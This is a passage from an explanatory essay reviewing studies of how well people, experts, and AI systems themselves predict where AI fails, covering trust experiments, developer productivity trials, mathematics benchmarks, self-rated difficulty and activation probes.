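Lower trust in a black box does not seem to fully explain the difference. Participants did expect less of it from the start, but the effect on full adoption remained after Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for those initial expectations. By the end, participants' beliefs about the black box on easy problems no longer predicted their beliefs about it on hard ones, as one would expect if they had stopped thinking of it as having a single level of ability.

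The evidence that the black box improves decisions is weaker than the evidence that it reduces over-adoption. In an earlier and larger sample, with 150 and 159 people, full adoption was also less common with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they ran a second sample with clearer labels, "grade school" and "high school". They found the improvement only in that second sample.

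Even with "Morgan", more than half the participants made the choice that full projection rules out, so most of them had learned something they could not have learned if the extreme version of the theory were true. Over-adoption also would lower scores only slightly in this experiment. Of 20 problems, the best choice would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, full adoption 13.2, and refusing the AI altogether 10.1. Dreyfuss and Raux chose the success rates to make over-adoption likely, so the 34% does not show how common it is in ordinary work.

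### Mistakes that no person would make

People can project things other than difficulty onto an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares a parent's question with a stock of prepared questions and shows the human-checked answer to the closest match. When it makes a mistake, it therefore shows a good answer to the wrong question.

Some of these mistakes look more sensible than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on whether to put the seat in the front or the back is useless, but a person might have misunderstood the question that way. Advice on the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much stranger. Dreyfuss and Raux picked five pairs of real conversations. In each pair, two parents had asked for the same thing in different words and received answers that other parents rated equally useless, but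 one misunderstanding seemed much more reasonable than the other.

They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were the more reasonable mistakes for about half the parents and the stranger ones for the rest. The parents' estimate of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange mistakes than after the reasonable ones, and their trust in it fell 75% more. Parents could then choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes and 39% of those who had seen strange ones. In the following three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. This last result is fragile because only about 15 people in the first group and 6 in the second used the chatbot.

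Both groups judged the same chatbot, which users generally rated as very helpful. The parents who saw the stranger mistakes were more likely to turn down a tool that would have helped them. In an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux suggested that developers might consider in training that some mistakes damage trust more than others. That could backfire if developers made errors look more reasonable without making them rarer, since plausible errors are harder to notice.

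### What one answer reveals about another

Vafa and colleagues studied a much broader range of questions, using 16,347 from 79 tasks in two collections of AI tests. These covered subjects such as law, chemistry and moral philosophy, as well as logic puzzles. A participant first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw the model's answer to another question and could revise the estimate. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 of these judgments.

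For most pairs drawn at random, people did not change their estimate. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, does little to change what people expect of its arithmetic. To collect more changed estimates, the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would produce them, then drew most of the later pairs from those. The full set of 18,972 judgments therefore contains far more changed estimates than a random set would.

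The changes that did occur were partly predictable. Given one test pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT identified the one that had about 81% of the time. A method that used only whether the model had answered correctly was right 60% of the time, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 69%. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

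Dreyfuss and Raux think their account can explain why most pairs have no effect. People may believe that skill in maths goes with skill in physics but not with skill in literature, so an answer in one subject changes their expectations only in related ones. If so, a successful demonstration on burst-pipe claims would neither make the manager overconfident about disability claims nor correct any false belief she already had about them. Her first impression would then matter even more, and Dreyfuss and Raux found that a task's difficulty for humans influences first impressions.

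### When the better model is the worse choice

If people decide what to give an AI, its results depend on their choices as well as on its abilities. Vafa and colleagues express this as:

deployed performance = Σₓ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x))

The letter f stands for the model, x for a question and f(x) for the model's answer. The term t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The share of the model's work that consists of question x is h(x|f), which depends on f because people give different work to different models. Multiplying t(x, f(x)) by h(x|f) and summing over all questions (Σₓ) gives the share of correct answers among the questions people give the model.

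Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model 1 can do nothing else. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose there are 100 questions on each topic. Users see that model 1 can do only arithmetic, so they give it only the 100 arithmetic questions, and its deployed performance is 100%. Users see model 2 succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus, assume it can also do single-variable calculus, and give it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right, so its deployed performance is 67%, even though it is the more capable model.

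Model 2 may still be the better choice, because it also gives twice as many correct answers. If each correct answer gains g and each wrong answer costs c, compared with leaving the question to a person, model 1 is worth 100g and model 2 is worth 200g − 100c. Model 2 is therefore worse only if c is greater than g. If a correct answer gains $2 and a wrong one costs $1, model 2 is worth $300 and model 1 is worth $200. If a wrong answer costs $5 instead, model 2 loses $100. A user who knew that model 2 gets the single-variable questions wrong would leave those to a person and gain 200g, whatever errors cost.

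The same reasoning gives a rule for when to use a model. If a wrong answer costs α times what a correct one gains, handing over a question pays only when the chance of success is at least α/(1 + α). That is 50% when the two are equal and 99% when an error costs 99 times as much. Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions to estimate what people would believe about eight models after seeing one answer, then scored how well those beliefs matched the models' real answers. Confidence in correct answers and doubt about wrong ones both raised the score, with doubt counting α times as much. These are the scores for four of the eight:

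| Model | 50% needed | 90% needed | 95% needed | 99% needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

When errors were weighted no more heavily than correct answers, people's beliefs matched GPT-4's performance best. At the 99% threshold, the match was worst for GPT-4 and best for Alpaca, one of the smallest models. Scores at that threshold also fell with size across the three Llama-2 models, from 0.388 for the smallest to 0.381 for the largest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. For example, people who saw the largest Llama-2 keep track of football players swapping positions became more confident that it could solve an almost identical puzzle, which it then got wrong.

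The reversal is small, however. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst scores differ by only 0.013. The scores are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and they use BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, not the beliefs of actual users. GPT-4 still came first at the 90% threshold.

The score also doesn't account for how many errors a model makes. At the 99% threshold, it is almost entirely people's average doubt about the model on the questions it gets wrong. Suppose a weak model with Alpaca's score gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong and a strong one with GPT-4's score gets 150 wrong. If people's chance of handing over each question equals their confidence in the model, they would hand over about 304 of the questions the weak model gets wrong and about 93 of those the strong one gets wrong. The finding is evidence that people were slightly worse at spotting where GPT-4 would fail, but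 it doesn't show that they would have been safer with Alpaca.

### An experiment in which easy errors did little extra harm

If people assume AI finds the same tasks hard as humans do, its errors on easy tasks should put them off more than its errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 US adults and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants first watched an AI tool try to produce ten diagrams from written descriptions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

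Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 for each diagram it got right. For each task the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This gave participants a reason to bid what they thought the tool was worth.

As expected, more errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But the difficulty of the diagrams the tool had failed on made little difference. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, and the adjusted difference of about one cent was not statistically significant. This difference did not grow when the tool made more errors.

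Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well an AI's pattern of success matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the AI can and cannot do. A calculator multiplies better than any person but cannot hold a conversation, and people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it does. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, since a few examples are enough to confirm what the user already thought. But users can also reach clarity through experience, or because the pattern is easy to see. A claims system that failed on every file with two policy numbers would be poorly aligned with the clerks' expectations, but its limits would be clear once they noticed the rule.

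The pattern of errors in the experiment was easy to see because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of complexity, so the errors were grouped at one end. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which the errors depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in the labels, or occur at random. They expect that people would use the AI less if they could not make out the pattern than if it merely surprised them.

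The null result does not rule out a modest effect. The standard error was about one cent, so the data are compatible with a difference of up to roughly three cents, which is as much as two additional errors lowered bids. Bids were also an insensitive measure. Going from one error in ten to five in ten should lower the expected reward by 20 cents, but participants lowered their bids by only 6 cents. They had to write their own descriptions for the tool, so doubts about their skill may have affected their bids.

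The average bid also can't show whether people learned which diagrams the tool tended to fail on. A participant who learned that it failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average about the same as if they had ignored the pattern. The comparison shows only that errors on simple diagrams did not put people off noticeably more overall.

The experiment also does not challenge projection's first prediction, that before people have seen an AI work, they expect less of it on tasks they find hard themselves. It found some signs of the second prediction. Errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' general opinion of how useful AI is to them more than errors on hard ones did. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five easy errors led to clearly lower bids than five hard ones, but Anthis and colleagues had not planned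 that comparison, so it needs repeating. One reading of the evidence as a whole is that easy errors affect what people believe about an AI more reliably than whether they use it. The parents who turned away from Dewey are an exception, though they were put off by how strange its mistakes were, as that experiment did not vary how hard the questions were.

### Which findings may outlast the models

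The two older studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, so ChatGPT 3.5's flat success rate on school maths and GPT-4's last place at the 99% threshold may not hold for stronger models. Human judgments of difficulty sometimes predict how well such models perform. *SciPredict* (2026), which tested language models on predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments, found that they were more accurate on tasks that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible.

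The findings about people are more likely to last, because they don't depend on how good the AI is. People expect an AI to struggle where they would, lose more confidence when it fails an easy problem than a hard one, and rarely change what they expect elsewhere because of a single answer. But the same expectations can lead to different mistakes as systems improve. The participants who expected ChatGPT to get 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest right were too confident about the easy ones. If a newer model got 98% of both right, the same expectations would be too low by 8 percentage points on the easy problems and 33 on the hard ones. People would then lose more by not giving the AI hard work than by trusting it with easy work.

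Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalise differently as they come to understand language models better, and recommend collecting new data over time. In Anthis and colleagues' study, participants who followed AI news or stories at least a few times a year did not show the stronger reaction to easy errors. That would fit such a change, but it could also reflect the kind of person who follows AI.

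Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that projection is irrational. Someone who knows almost nothing about a system needs a starting point, and how a person would do is at least a familiar one. The alternative is to ignore human difficulty and learn about each kind of task separately, which avoids the error but takes far more observations. The claims office could sensibly start from human difficulty if the system's errors roughly followed it, but would be misled if they clustered on letters that clerks find simple.

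Nearly all of these participants were members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The parents had a personal interest in the questions Dewey was asked, but none of the three studies chose people for their professional skill at the work they judged.

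## Whether experts predict AI performance better than others

According to the fourth step of the argument, even an experienced claims adjuster cannot say which letters an AI system will get wrong. A claims manager who wanted to know where the system will fail would ask her most experienced adjuster rather than members of the public.

People ask experts for three kinds of forecast about AI. The first is about a single task, such as whether the system will decide a particular letter correctly. The second is about the average effect of using the system, such as whether it will save the office time after staff check and correct its work. The third is about the trend over years. An expert can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. For example, an expert who correctly predicts that errors will fall from 20 per 100 letters to 10 within a year may still be unable to predict which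 10 letters the system will get wrong.

Expertise plausibly helps people predict AI performance, because experts can see what a task requires. An insurance adjuster knows that a claim for a burst pipe may depend on who owned the flat on the day it burst, and that a short, friendly letter can raise a question of fraud. Someone who does not notice these difficulties cannot consider whether an AI would miss them too.

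An expert in clerical work knows from experience what clerks find hard. If she assumes an AI system will find the same tasks hard, knowing more precisely what people struggle with helps her only to the extent that the system's errors follow the same pattern. In Tuck and Verma's Spelling Bee puzzles, the number of people who found each word was only a loose guide to which words the models missed.

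### Scoring a forecast

Comparing forecasters requires a score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A lower score is better. The team leader who gave each of 100 appeals an 80% chance was off by 0.2 on the 80 the system got right and by 0.8 on the 20 it got wrong, so her score is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100, or 0.16. If the adjuster reads the same appeals, she might give 70 of them a 95% chance and the other 30 a 45% chance. If the system gets 67 of the first group and 13 of the second right, her score is about 0.10. She is about as well calibrated as the team leader, but she also gives the manager something to act on, because 17 of the 20 errors are among the 30 appeals she doubted.

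Log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives an AI a 99.9% chance of succeeding at a task it then fails loses 6.9 points, about as much as someone loses in total by answering 50% on ten tasks.

| Forecast for 100 appeals, 80 of which succeed | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
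| 50% for every appeal | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Team leader: 80% for every appeal | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Her colleague: 60% for the 80 successes, 40% for the 20 failures | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Adjuster: 95% for 70 appeals, 45% for 30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The colleague and the team leader have the same Brier score, even though the colleague discriminates perfectly and the team leader not at all. Brier scores combine calibration and discrimination, so a poor score alone is not enough to tell which of the two a forecaster lacks.

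### A guessing game about GPT-4

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2023), is an online game in which players see a question and state the probability that the launch version of GPT-4 answered it correctly. The questions range from the capital of France to the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe.

Carlini's results page lists players' average log loss on each of 28 questions. The mean of these averages is about 1.40, twice the 0.69 that a player gets by answering 50% every time. The average was below 0.69 on only two questions, the capital of France (0.12) and an integration by parts (0.56).

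Such losses are a sign of overconfidence, but they are compatible with a fair ability to rank the tasks. A player who always answers 99% or 1% and is on the right side for 70% of the questions has a log loss of 1.39. Answering 70% or 30% instead would lower her loss to 0.61, even though she would still sort the questions into the same two groups. A few extremely overconfident players can also raise the average a lot. If nine players in ten answer 50% and the tenth gives a probability of 0.1% to the actual outcome, their average loss is 1.31.

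The questions were also unusually hard to forecast, because Carlini asks readers to send in ones that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses. Almost any forecaster would score badly on questions chosen this way. The players were self-selected, and the published averages do not separate experts from others. The game therefore shows how confidently people forecast GPT-4's performance on odd questions in 2023, but not whether a chess player would have done better than others on the chess question.

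### Experts and particular tasks

Direct evidence on whether experts predict AI performance better than others is scarce. In the closest work discussed here, experts grade tasks but don't forecast what an AI will do with them, though studies that collect such forecasts may exist. To settle the question, researchers could ask doctors, lawyers, mathematicians or programmers to read a set of tasks from their own field and estimate the probability that a named current model will succeed at each one. Laypeople and people who know the model well but not the field would do the same. Researchers would then run the model and compare the accuracy of the three groups' forecasts.

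Much of that work is in mathematics, where people now record their judgments before an AI tries the problem. An expert who judges a problem's difficulty after learning the result may unknowingly fit the judgment to it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), written after an AI system settled a well-known problem in geometry, a mathematician mentions the habit of explaining AI solutions away as "easier than expected with hindsight".

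*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on mathematical discovery with AI, describes an extension of the FrontierMath tests. In May 2026, 500 mathematicians and theoretical physicists met in five cities to write unsolved problems. Proposers and referees graded each problem in advance by how much a solution would matter. By the autumn, AI systems, alone or with people, had solved 6 of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems, 2 of the 18 that would be a "solid result", 1 of the 6 "major advances" and 1 of the 3 "breakthroughs". That is 20% of the problems in the two lower grades and 22% in the two higher ones.

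The grades did not predict which problems would be solved. This is weak evidence against expert judgment because the grades measured importance, which is different from difficulty. The sample was also small: one more solution among the nine problems in the higher grades would have raised their share by 11 percentage points. People also contributed to half of the ten solutions.

The same lecture puts the chance that AI alone can solve a generic, well-defined research problem at 90%. AI alone solved 5 of these 49 open problems, or about 10%. Both figures can be right, since problems that everyone has failed to solve tend to be harder. But anyone who used the 90% figure to predict AI's success rate on such problems would overestimate it by a factor of about nine.

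For the hardest problems, human difficulty is a reasonably good guide to what AI will find hard. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The organisers chose them in advance for their interest and difficulty, and included only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. With a budget of $300 per problem, the AI solved 3%, or about two problems. Someone who had given every problem a 3% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.03, far better than the adjuster's 0.10, without any idea which two the AI would solve. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between people who forecast the same tasks. It also takes little expertise to know that an open problem is hard, because everyone who has tried to solve it is known to have failed.

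*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Before the test, the contributors registered how difficult they thought each problem was, for example by how long it had taken them to solve. At least two expert referees graded each AI solution. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system earned a passing grade. None made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

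One of the seven shows that an expert who knows a related proof may still not know whether an AI can adapt it. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted problems that an AI could not solve by appealing to a closely related proof in the literature, and they screened the candidates for this. The second problem passed the screening, yet three of the four systems solved it by adapting a proof that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already published for a similar problem.

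The same result also supports the case for expertise. Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the systems tended to do best on problems whose structure resembled that of published results, a resemblance that a mathematician in the field can recognise but a layperson cannot. In *SciPredict*, models also did better on the tasks that experts had rated as easier. Both findings suggest that experts can recognise features that affect AI performance, though neither shows that they predict it better than other forecasters.

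### Developers who misjudged their own speed

One good experiment on the average effect of using AI includes forecasts from several kinds of expert. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had contributed to their large, mature software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and models that were among the best in early 2025.

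Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result and paid them for accuracy. The table applies all the forecasts and the measured effect to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
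| Measured result | 119 |

The work took longer with AI, although all the average forecasts were that AI would save time. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been slight, but the average forecasts all lie well outside that interval.

The developers' predictions were 14 or 15 percentage points closer to the actual result than the outside experts' were. This is some evidence that domain expertise, or at least knowing the project, helps. The machine learning experts did no better than the economists, so general knowledge of AI gave them no visible advantage in predicting its effect on this work.

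The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about what AI would add. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not.

AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they rated themselves expert at, though Becker and colleagues call the evidence for this moderate. Some developers had noticed the pattern, including one who said that the AI could not outperform him on a specialised part of the code that he maintained. But even after weeks of work with the tools, the developers missed how much this mattered overall.

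The result is also old. In a second trial, which METR (2026) began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Forty-seven new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR calls these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made their time hard to record.

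METR's view that the time saving would be larger if the missing tasks were included depends partly on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will speed up. The blogger TFD (2026) tested this on the published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI reduced completion time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. If the difference is real, programmers can partly rank tasks by how much AI will help, even when they misjudge the average. But TFD gives no margin of error and chose the one-hour cut-off after trying others in search of a large difference. Tasks on which AI could save an hour are also longer than most, and length alone could explain the difference.

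### Consultants who knew the trap

The developers misjudged time, and the consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* could also get the answer wrong. In that experiment, 758 Boston Consulting Group employees worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts.

About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe. The researchers had chosen these tasks because GPT-4 did such work well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks on average than those without it, and worked 25.1% faster. Their answers averaged 5.7 for quality on a ten-point scale with GPT-4 alone and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the course, compared with 4.4 without AI.

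The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands to develop. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but the accompanying interviews contained details that changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the course.

This result bears on the argument that experts know the traps in their work. The consultants did know them, since more than four in five found the right answer without AI, but that share fell by 14 to 25 percentage points among those given AI. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would fail it without a lot of guidance, so the fall doesn't measure how often consultants meet such work. The result also comes from a single case and a model from 2023.

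The experiment did not measure whether consultants could predict GPT-4's performance. A consultant might have expected it to struggle but accepted its answer without checking it properly. Still, if most consultants had foreseen that GPT-4 would misread the interviews, they could have done the analysis themselves and matched the group without AI.

### Forecasting the trend

When experts forecast AI progress over years, they can instead underestimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

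This is compatible with the developer trial, where experts expected too much of AI. Benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained tasks with a clear score, while the developers' work depended on unwritten knowledge of code that had grown for years, and they had to review and fix what the AI produced. A model can therefore improve on benchmarks faster than experts expect and still help with this kind of work less than they expect, so a manager can't correct an expert's forecasts by always raising or lowering them by a fixed amount.

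The institute also compared experts' predictions with what happened, not with other people's predictions, so its finding does not by itself show that others would have done better. And although the median expert underestimated AI performance, not every expert necessarily did. The mathematician in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* bets that progress in AI mathematics will not plateau soon.

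The same essay shows how the trend can make a forecast about particular tasks out of date. It considers the idea that AI cannot yet find proofs that need a long sequence of hints. Mathematicians can judge roughly how many hints a proof would need, so if the idea is right, they have a way to predict where AI will fail. But according to the essay, there is little reason to expect the idea to still be true in two years, unless AI is for some fundamental reason worse than people at searching through possible hints.

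### Whether familiarity with the model matters more

Expertise in the work may not be enough to predict how an AI will perform, and the evidence that ordinary experience with the AI helps is weak. In the 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who had not, with no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. With 16 developers, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

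In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers worked with a coding agent, an AI that can edit files and run commands. Three who had used Cursor before together resolved 3 of their 4 issues, compared with 13 of 25 for the others. One more failure would have brought the experienced group down to 2 of 4 and erased the difference. Developers who gave the agent expert knowledge also tended to do better. Both results concern getting good work out of an AI, which someone can do well without being able to predict when it will fail.

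Lessons in how to get more out of an AI may raise people's trust in it without teaching them where it goes wrong. The consultants' short course slightly improved their work on the shoe tasks, where GPT-4 was strong. But on the brand case, consultants who had taken the course did worse than those who had GPT-4 without the course, although that difference was significant only at the 10% level.

Experience may teach so little partly because it often comes without the right feedback. Developers in Becker and colleagues' trial did each task only once, either with AI or without. They couldn't see how long the same task would have taken the other way, so nothing contradicted their belief that AI had saved 20% of the time. It is easier to learn whether an AI got a particular task right, provided someone finds out the right answer. With such feedback, more than half the participants in Dreyfuss and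 Raux's experiment learned where to use the AI.

The people who set the consultants' tasks included senior consultants who knew the work, but they did not trust their own judgment of what GPT-4 could do. They too relied on feedback, testing both sets of tasks on GPT-4 repeatedly until they were satisfied that one set was within its abilities and the other was beyond them.

Even someone who has watched AI models attempt a set of problems can badly underestimate how other systems will do on the same problems soon afterwards. When Abouzaid and colleagues screened their problems in April 2026, several leading models had 30 minutes for each one, and none solved any of the ten that made it into the final set. About a month later, the four systems in the main test had up to 24 hours for the whole set and together solved seven. One was a stronger version of a model from the screening, and the other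 three were programs that call publicly available models and organise their work.

The best forecaster may therefore need both kinds of knowledge. Testing can show, for example, that AI does well on problems that resemble published ones, but it can take an expert to recognise those problems. In the claims office, the technician might discover that the system fails when two policies cover the same damage. If a letter mentions only one policy, it may take the adjuster to realise that the claimant's landlord will have another.

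An office can test for itself who forecasts best. It can take 100 old letters whose correct decisions it knows, ask the adjuster, the technician and a new clerk for the probability that the system will decide each one correctly, and then run the system. A gap as large as that between the team leader's 0.16 and the adjuster's 0.10 would be nearly three times its standard error, so 100 letters would usually be enough to detect it. The result would apply only to that system and that mix of letters, so the office would have to repeat the test when either changed.

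## Whether an AI or a test record can predict its failures

The claims office could also get its forecasts without asking a person. The manager could have the AI system rate each letter before deciding it. The vendor could look in the system's internal computations for signs that it is likely to fail. Or someone could train a separate program on the letters the system got right and wrong.

Many studies of these methods measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that the forecast was higher for a randomly chosen task the AI got right than for a randomly chosen task it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. In the earlier example of 100 appeals, the adjuster would score 0.84 and the team leader, who gave every appeal the same chance, would score 0.5.

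### Asking the model

The easiest method is self-rating, in which the user asks the model how hard a task is, usually on a scale from 1 to 10, before it tries the task. But a language model can't run itself in advance to see what it would answer, as Ezra, Weizman and Azaria point out in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025). Its rating has to come from other clues, such as what people have written about similar tasks, and a rating based on that may only reflect how hard the task is for people.

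In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected difficulty ratings from more than 20 models, including GPT-5, for about 4,200 questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT. The models also answered the questions. Their ratings were hardly better than chance at separating the questions they got right from those they got wrong.

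This is weaker evidence against self-rating than it seems, because the models were rating how hard the questions were for students and could see the correct answers. A model might do better if asked directly about its own chances of answering correctly. The ratings also predicted students' results poorly. Their rank correlation with those results averaged 0.28, and GPT-5 (0.34) did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44). Li and colleagues also found that the models agreed more with each other than with the students' results, so a second model's opinion would not be very independent.

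*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) used a more direct test, in which the models did not see the answers. It gave 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems to 38 models and separately asked each model to rate every problem without solving it. The table groups the results by the model's rating.

| Model's rating (1 to 10) | Answers correct | Problems the model never solved in ten attempts |
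|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 42.3% |

The models' ratings identified the hardest problems, but the models did no better on problems they rated 2 than on those they rated 6. Withholding every problem that a model rated above 7.5 would remove 17% of the problems and 27% of the errors. Accuracy would rise from 60% on all the problems to just under 65% on the rest. This is better than withholding problems at random, but most of the errors would remain.

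Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage to each problem. This lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, yet the models rated the altered problems an average of 0.18 points easier on the ten-point scale. That difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but the ratings should have risen and clearly did not. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on the problems the models had rated easiest and by 6 on those they had rated hardest, partly because they were already failing many of the hardest ones. A claimant who adds a paragraph about a neighbour's flood might therefore make the system more likely to err without raising its difficulty rating for the letter.

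Ezra and colleagues asked models to rank four questions by how hard they would find them. The larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that reason at length before answering got more questions right than those that don't (88% versus 80%), but they were no better at ranking them. The test counts one question as harder than another if the model gets only that one wrong or, when it gets both right or both wrong, if its answer to that one is longer. With 88% of answers correct, more than three-quarters of pairs would consist of two correct answers, so the score mostly reflects how well a model predicts the length of its answers.

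### Asking about more than confidence

A single confidence rating may be too crude to predict failure. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate seven things after each answer, including their confidence, the effort the task took and their ability to do it. The questions came from 38 tasks, from coding to moral judgment. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability worked better on tasks that mainly required recalling facts. Ratings of how pleasant the task was added almost nothing to the predictions.

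Using each model's best rating instead of confidence raised AUROC by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. This probably overstates the gain somewhat, because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results. A rating given after the answer comes too late to help the manager decide which letters to give the system, but it could help her staff choose which proposals to read closely.

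In a smaller test, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let six models decline hard questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it was right on 32% of the questions it chose to answer, and this rose to 39% when it first considered how much effort each question would take. DeepSeek V3.2 improved from 38% to 53% when it considered confidence, effort and ability together, but nearly half the answers it chose to give were still wrong. Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly improved. Its ratings contained useful information, but it rarely used them to decline the right questions. An office that used self-ratings would therefore do better to set its own cut-off than to let the system decide when to decline.

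### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model will succeed. The simplest kind has this form:

P(success) = σ(w · h)

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the model, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the S-shaped curve σ turns the total into a probability. To find the weights, researchers run the model on many questions with known answers, record the activations and mark each of the model's answers right or wrong. They then choose the weights that best separate the right answers from the wrong ones. For a new question, they compute the probe's forecast after the model has read the question but before it writes anything.

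Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on several small and medium-sized models, using mathematics and programming problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, the same as the adjuster's in the example above. The next table shows results on mathematics for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with three reasoning settings. The model answered each problem five times, and its most common answer counted as its final answer. The last two columns give the AUROC of predictors that used only the words of the question or only its length, for comparison.

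| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | Probe | Words of the question | Length of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe beat both simpler predictors at every setting, but it became less accurate as the model reasoned more. A model that works through a problem at length can recover from a bad start or go wrong halfway, and activations from before it begins may contain little about either. This loss of accuracy matters because the leading models now reason at length. The figures for the high setting are imprecise because they are averages over three sets of problems, one of which has only 30 problems, and the model failed two of those. A more complex probe scored 0.76 at the same setting.

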